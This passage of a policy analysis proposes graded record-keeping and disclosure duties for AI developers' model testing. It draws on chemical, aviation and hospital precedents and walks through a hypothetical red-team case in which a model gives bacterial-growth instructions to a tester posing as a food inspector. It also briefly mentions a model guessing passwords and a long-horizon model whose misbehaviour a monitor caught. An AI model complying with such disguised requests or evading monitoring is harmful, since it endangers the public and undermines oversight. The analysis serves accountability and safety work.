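| Unsuccessful phase 2 trials reported | 60% | 75% |
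| Successful phase 2 trials reported | 85% | 92% |
| Median length of a phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | Nearly 70% | Under 50% |

The rule seems to have worked as intended, since reporting rose most for failures. Development also slowed. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had about eight active sites before the rule and fewer than four afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of comparison can't rule out other causes, such as rising costs.

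There is some evidence that companies were waiting to learn from their rivals. After 2017, companies were less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. This pattern did not appear before the rule. A company can save money by waiting if a competitor will soon have to publish the outcome of a very similar experiment, so the slowdown may have had little to do with fear of bad results. Reporting results confidentially to a regulator would not create this incentive.

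Disclosure duties may have some good effects for companies. NEOMA, a French business school, describes a study that found earlier US disclosure rules had a positive effect on drug companies' innovation strategies, though patients did not always benefit.

### Protecting companies that inspect themselves

Some US states tried the opposite approach and gave legal protection to companies that checked themselves for environmental violations. Oregon passed the first environmental audit privilege law in 1993, and more than twenty states later adopted privilege, immunity or both. Privilege lets a company keep the report of its own inspection out of court. Immunity spares it some or all penalties for violations that it finds, reports and fixes. These laws generally don't protect measurements that the company already had to collect, and a company can lose the protection if it doesn't correct a violation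 promptly.

The evidence that privilege increases auditing is weak. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers and found no sign that those in states with audit laws audited more. This may be partly because state laws could not stop the federal government from taking action. Companies also had other reasons to audit. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of companies that ran audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

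The evidence for immunity is stronger. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, who study regulation, examined an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. In 2008 they reported that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. They measured disclosure, not how much companies inspected, so their results don't show whether protection leads to more testing. But they do suggest that leniency works best when companies think they might otherwise be caught. The EPA relied on the same combination of leniency and risk of detection when it capped penalties for late chemical studies.

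### Protected reports in aviation and hospitals

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning anyone else.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes identifying details before sharing its findings. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, agrees not to use the reports in enforcement. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the agency may still record the violation. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations aren't protected,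 and a pilot the agency has found in violation within the previous five years can't avoid a penalty by reporting.

NASA has received well over 1.5 million reports and has used them to issue many safety alerts. The volume suggests that people trust the reporting system, but nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because there is no comparable nationwide group of pilots without it. The number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

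Aviation combines this protection with compulsory recording. Airliners must carry flight data and cockpit voice recorders, so a pilot can't keep the facts of a crash out of the record by choosing not to write a report. US law restricts the public release of the cockpit recordings.

Hospitals have a different kind of protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to an approved patient safety organisation, and courts generally can't order anyone to disclose it. The Act doesn't protect the patient's medical record, even if the hospital sends a copy with the analysis. If a nurse gives ten times the right dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart showing the dose, but not the hospital's discussion of why it happened.

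In 2019 inspectors at the US health department reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those hospitals, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future errors. The 80% figure reflects the opinions of hospitals that had chosen to join the programme, not measurements of harm to patients. Courts have disagreed about where the protection ends. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to make.

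### Why AI developers may keep testing

An AI developer can't build a useful model without constantly testing it to learn whether each change to the training worked, whereas a chemical company can sell a solvent without knowing whether it causes cancer. The earlier calculation therefore gains a benefit that the developer gets whether or not it finds a defect. Even with *D* at 35, the developer would run the test if the result were worth more than 0.5 to its engineers.

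In the password script example, Heron's developer wants to know about the guesses because they may reveal a faulty training environment, as similar behaviour did at Anthropic. A record duty is unlikely to make the company give up that information, and more likely to change how the researcher works. She might describe the result to a colleague instead of writing it down, or the company might bring in lawyers to direct the testing. Automatic logging prevents some of this, because she can't easily test a model on the company's servers without using its software.

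Disclosure duties are more likely to discourage tests that mainly produce bad news. Engineers can improve Heron's coding without knowing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and a study of whether it makes lonely users lonelier could threaten a profitable feature. Meta had plenty of commercial reasons to study how people used Facebook, but it still ended Project Mercury after an unwelcome result. A developer might also be less willing to test an old model once millions of people are using it, because a bad result would then be evidence about harm that had already happened.

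Avoiding tests protects AI developers less than it protects chemical companies, because outside researchers can cheaply test many behaviours of a released model, whereas an animal study takes specialised laboratories and sometimes years. A developer that doesn't check whether its model guesses passwords may learn that it does from outside researchers a week after launch. But outsiders can't test an unreleased model, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, or easily study effects that take months to appear.

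There is little direct evidence from AI so far. California's SB 53 is too new and too narrow to show much about how developers would respond to a broader duty. It is also unknown how large *D* and *L* are for a real developer, and they probably differ greatly between a well-funded company with a reputation to protect and a small one trying to survive until its next release.

Lawmakers can add a duty to conduct the tests that developers have least reason to run, as the European Code of Practice does. The Code's quality standard makes it harder to satisfy that duty with a cursory test that seldom finds anything, but a signatory that fears bad results could still choose weak tests for the lighter evaluations it runs during training.

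## How a graded duty would work inside an AI developer

A company has less to fear from a bad result if few outsiders will see it. A graded duty therefore makes a developer keep records of almost every test but hand over only a small part of them. The scheme below combines existing proposals, and its thresholds and time limits are illustrative. No developer or legislature has adopted it as a whole.

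| Part | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Automatic logging | Save the transcript of every run on a covered model |
| Register | List and count all runs, including discarded ones |
| Exclusion note | Explain in a sentence or two why a report leaves out a run |
| Content trigger | Send any finding on a list of serious behaviours to a named reviewer, who has two working days to assess it |
| Deletion dates | Delete ordinary transcripts after two years and those behind serious findings after five, but keep the register and notes for ten. A legal hold suspends all these dates |
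| Staged disclosure | Tell a regulator or auditor before the public |

A covered model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California's threshold, or one that matches such a model on standard capability tests. It doesn't have to be on sale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

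### One finding from start to finish

Suppose the six colleagues who spend an afternoon attacking Heron hold 180 conversations with it. In 12 of them, a tester poses as a food-safety inspector and asks about growing dangerous bacteria, and Heron gives detailed instructions three times. Someone pastes the most alarming answer into the team's chat thread.

Under the scheme, the chat interface saves all 180 conversations automatically. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how to build such a log and provides a working version. Small additions to a company's training and serving software send a record of each event to a shared log. The tool also works in one-off scripts, so it can record exploratory testing, but only if the researcher remembers to include it.

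METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests a way around this problem. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the European Code, and doesn't present it as an ideal. In one of its examples, most staff can use a model only through approved interfaces, which log every interaction. The twenty-line password script would then leave a record even if its author didn't intend to keep one.

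To make tampering visible, Ojewale and colleagues give each record a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If someone later changes "three successes" to "one", the fingerprint no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could still hide a change by recomputing all the later fingerprints, or could delete the last few records. The company can guard against this by regularly giving the newest fingerprint to an outsider. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logging is older than today's AI systems. But this kind of logging can't reveal a run that was never entered in the log.

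Researchers who dislike being logged can't easily test Heron elsewhere, but they may stop writing down what they think of the results. Ojewale and colleagues warn against letting logs legitimise the surveillance of workers, and say the company should also record who reads them. Banning the use of logs in performance reviews would give researchers one less reason to avoid the logs.

Users need protection too, since some tests replay real customers' chats. For these, the log could store a fingerprint of the chat and a pointer to it instead of a copy. If the customer deletes the chat, nobody can repeat that part of the test, but the company can't use its record duty as an excuse to keep it.

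The register entry for the afternoon gives the date, the team, the checkpoint and the number of conversations. Nobody has to write a plan or describe a method. The log includes the failed attacks, so anyone investigating the pasted answer can find that the disguise worked in three of 12 attempts.

The entry also contains a fingerprint of the checkpoint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a cryptographic audit trail to show that a company has released the same model it evaluated. Such a trail would prove which model the company tested, but not how many times it did so.

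### Deciding that a finding is serious

The tester may report the three answers herself, but the scheme doesn't rely on her because software also searches the transcripts. A simple word search is not enough. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched records of cybersecurity tests for refusals, using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but when they read the transcripts they saw that models also refused in other words. Their guide covers any existing logs, including those of informal tests, but doesn't require anyone to keep them.

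A language model can recognise more kinds of wording, but it also makes mistakes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise people looking for rare dangerous acts to focus on not missing any, because they can easily discard false alarms by hand.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar route for safety incidents. An employee or a monitoring system flags a possible incident, staff rate its severity and investigate, and the company checks whether it must report the incident to anyone outside. The framework has no separate rule for exploratory tests, but an employee could presumably use this route to report an alarming result from one.

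Without a deadline, a busy reviewer can leave a finding undecided until after the launch. OpenAI stops a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Similarly, a finding in the graded scheme counts as serious if the reviewer misses the two-day deadline.

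Heron's reviewer is a biologist who doesn't work on the launch. She finds two of the answers accurate, but the third contains an error that would ruin the procedure. She classes the finding as serious. The scheme also requires her to try the attack on the company's older model, which is already on sale, because a company that feared the result might otherwise skip this check. The attack works four times in 100.

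### Leaving the result out of the system card

The engineers retrain Heron and repeat the attack 200 times without a success. If the attempts are independent, a true success rate above about 1.5% is unlikely. Twelve failed attempts would have been much weaker evidence, because an attack that works 10% of the time would still have a 28% chance of failing all 12 times.

Heron may have learned to refuse only people posing as food inspectors. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether a fix deals with the root cause or just the prompts testers used. Some of the 200 attempts should therefore use other disguises.

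The team wants to leave the original result out of the system card because it comes from an old checkpoint. That is reasonable, but the team must write an exclusion note recording why it left the result out, who decided, and whether that person had already seen the result. Ojewale and colleagues propose similar records for approvals and for exceptions to a company's normal controls.

Excluding results can make a large difference even when the reasons are good. Kirgis and colleagues re-examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which AI agents handle simulated customers, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Some tasks had ambiguous instructions, for example, and others had wrong answers in the grading key. Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. (The score is the share of tasks that a model completes correctly in all five attempts.)

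The researchers explained what was wrong with the tasks and withheld the original grades from the AI judges that reviewed the tasks. But they started with tasks that almost every model failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. A developer could do the reverse with a safety evaluation by looking for faults only where the model seemed dangerous. A good exclusion note would let an auditor notice this selective search.

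The notes don't have to take long to write. Dubois and colleagues removed all incomplete runs from their data with one line of code, and a single note could cover every run that a rule like this excludes.

### Deletion and disclosure

The company keeps all 12 food-inspector conversations for five years because it needs the nine failures to calculate how often the attack worked. The other 168 are set to expire after two years. Eighteen months after the test, a state attorney general starts investigating Heron's answers about biology. The company's lawyers issue a legal hold, which stops the deletion of all 180.

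Without minimum retention periods, automatic deletion can erase records an investigation needs. In an invented audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company's standard deletion schedule destroyed key incident data before the investigation. They mention keeping flagged sessions for 90 days in their sample remedy, but that would be too short for cases like OpenAI's, some of which came to light months later.

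A transcript with working instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium is a hazard because someone could steal it. The company should encrypt such transcripts and limit access to a few people. Two senior staff could approve early deletion of the most dangerous passages if no legal hold applies. The register would keep a description and a fingerprint of each deleted passage, so the deletion would not break the chain.

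The company must tell the regulator within 15 days because the attack also works on a model already on sale. A flaw found only in the unreleased Heron could wait for the next regular report. Charnock and colleagues propose such reports at least every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its internal models changes significantly. They want developers to explain how they stress-tested their safeguards, which could include a summary of informal red-teaming. They do not ask for raw logs or a count of exploratory runs.

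The regulator receives a page with the success rates, a general description of the disguise and the planned repair, but not Heron's instructions. An auditor who wants to check the page can read the transcripts in what Gomez and colleagues call a clean room, where computers have no outside connection and nobody can export data. Their proposal explicitly includes red-teaming logs, so it covers exploratory testing more directly than Charnock and colleagues' proposal does. The public learns about the flaw from a short notice after the company has repaired the model on sale.

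This order also protects trade secrets. A full list of Heron's tests could show competitors which training methods the company had tried and which had failed. Ojewale and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a signed reference to a record, with its fingerprint and a few harmless details. An auditor who later opens the transcript can use the fingerprint to check whether the company has changed it. In METR's example, the company also shows all its redactions to an independent expert, who comments on whether they were appropriate.

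Without context, the three bad answers could mislead a journalist or a jury. The scheme therefore requires anyone who discloses an excerpt to include the register entry, the number of attempts and any later tests of the same behaviour. This also stops the company from advertising its 200 refusals without mentioning the three answers that led to them.

### What the scheme would cost

Text takes up very little space. Dubois and colleagues ran 40 cybersecurity tasks ten times each, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. If every run had reached the limit, the text would have filled about four gigabytes, roughly as much as a film.

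For a rough estimate, assume Heron's developer does 2 million short runs a year, averaging 2,000 tokens each, and 100,000 long agent runs, averaging a million tokens each. A token takes four bytes, and tool output, other data and backups multiply the total by ten. Storage costs $0.25 per gigabyte per year, and staff who review transcripts cost $150 an hour. None of these figures comes from a real developer.

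| Item | Further assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storing transcripts | Two years of runs | $2,000 |
| Storing checkpoints | 100 checkpoints of two terabytes each | $50,000 |
| Building and maintaining the log | Two engineers at $300,000 each | $600,000 |
| First look at flagged runs | Software flags one run in 1,000, and each takes 30 minutes | $158,000 |
| Following up serious findings | One flagged run in 20 is serious, and each takes 27 hours, the EPA's estimate for a first report on a chemical | $425,000 |
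| One audit | 100 days of eight hours | $120,000 |

The total is about $1.4 million, of which transcript storage is less than 0.2%. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 100 days to audit one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation, so a company that wanted several audits would pay more.

The least certain figure is the share of runs that the software flags. If it flagged one run in 100, the first look alone would cost $1.6 million. The company would then be tempted to make the software less sensitive, so an auditor should regularly read a random sample of unflagged runs.

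People could not read every transcript. At 250 words a minute, a million-token transcript takes about 50 hours to read, and reading a year's runs would cost $780 million. Readers could skip much of a long transcript because it is computer output, but reading even a tenth of the text would cost far more than the rest of the scheme.

Disclosure is expensive for the same reason. If a court ordered the company to hand over 1% of a year's runs after removing personal data, trade secrets and dangerous instructions, storing those runs would cost about $10 a year. Reading them once to decide what to remove would cost $7.8 million, almost all of it for the 1,000 long runs.

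AI models can do some of this reading. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $300 in credits per transcript. At that price, AI analysis of the 1,000 long runs would cost $300,000, and people would still have to check the results. Letting an auditor read the originals in a clean room is usually cheaper because nobody has to prepare a redacted copy.

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training would hardly notice the $600,000 for engineers, but a start-up with twenty employees would. The capability threshold exempts most small developers. It could still cover a start-up that makes small changes to another company's large model, so the rule might apply only to companies that did most of the training themselves. Shared tools would help the small developers that are still covered. Kirgis and colleagues call for standard log formats, and several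 free programs already save test logs in an organised form.

### The case for equal duties

Under the graded scheme, the company gains little by calling a test exploratory, because it must log the test anyway. But the company still decides which findings are serious. A reviewer under pressure could dismiss Heron's instructions as textbook material, and the regulator would not find out about them. Equal duties would take this decision away from the company.

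Kirgis and colleagues come close to arguing for this. They think developers should normally release the logs of their internal benchmark tests, with restricted access where necessary, because developers currently ask the public to trust the results "without evidence" when they release a model. Their proposal does not cover informal attacks, but one of their main reasons for it also applies to those attacks. Evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an AI agent will take, so they need to look at what it did. In an exploratory session, testers know even less in advance about what they will find.

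Giving auditors equal access to records of informal tests would take fairly little extra work, because the company would already keep the logs under this scheme. Reporting those tests on the same terms as formal evaluations would be much harder. The European Code requires at least five sample transcripts from each relevant evaluation. If that rule applied to informal sessions, a company that held 10,000 a year would have to send at least 50,000 transcripts to the AI Office's small evaluation unit. Outsiders would also find many of the transcripts hard to interpret, since an informal attack has no fixed task or grading key.

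Random checks could partly substitute for equal reporting. In the cost estimate, reviewers dismiss about 2,000 flagged runs a year. If they wrongly dismissed 5% of these, an auditor who read 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if the company hid a single serious finding among the 2,000, the same sample would have only a 3% chance of including it. Supporters of equal duties can fairly object that this one finding may matter more than all the others.

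### The case for covering only formal evaluations

A rule limited to formal evaluations is easier to follow, because researchers don't have to judge whether each strange answer belongs on a list. Governor Hochul's objection to the breadth of New York's original law would apply even more strongly to a duty covering every run. The ten-year record-keeping rule in METR's example framework also covers only descriptions of model evaluations, not every interaction with a model.

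Developers also have scientific reasons for treating informal results differently, as Anthropic's staff did when they left less rigorous experiments out of the Claude 4 system card. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Researchers might become similarly cautious if a regulator could see every half-finished idea.

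These are good reasons not to publish informal results but weaker reasons not to keep them. Automatic logging takes almost none of a researcher's time, and a transcript that never leaves the company can't mislead the public. A team can also turn an important discovery into a formal evaluation, which a narrow rule would cover, but a record of the original discovery may still be useful.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. A few staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. It then tested its new monitoring system by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be low in severity.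 A record duty limited to formal evaluations would not have required OpenAI to keep the material it needed for that test.
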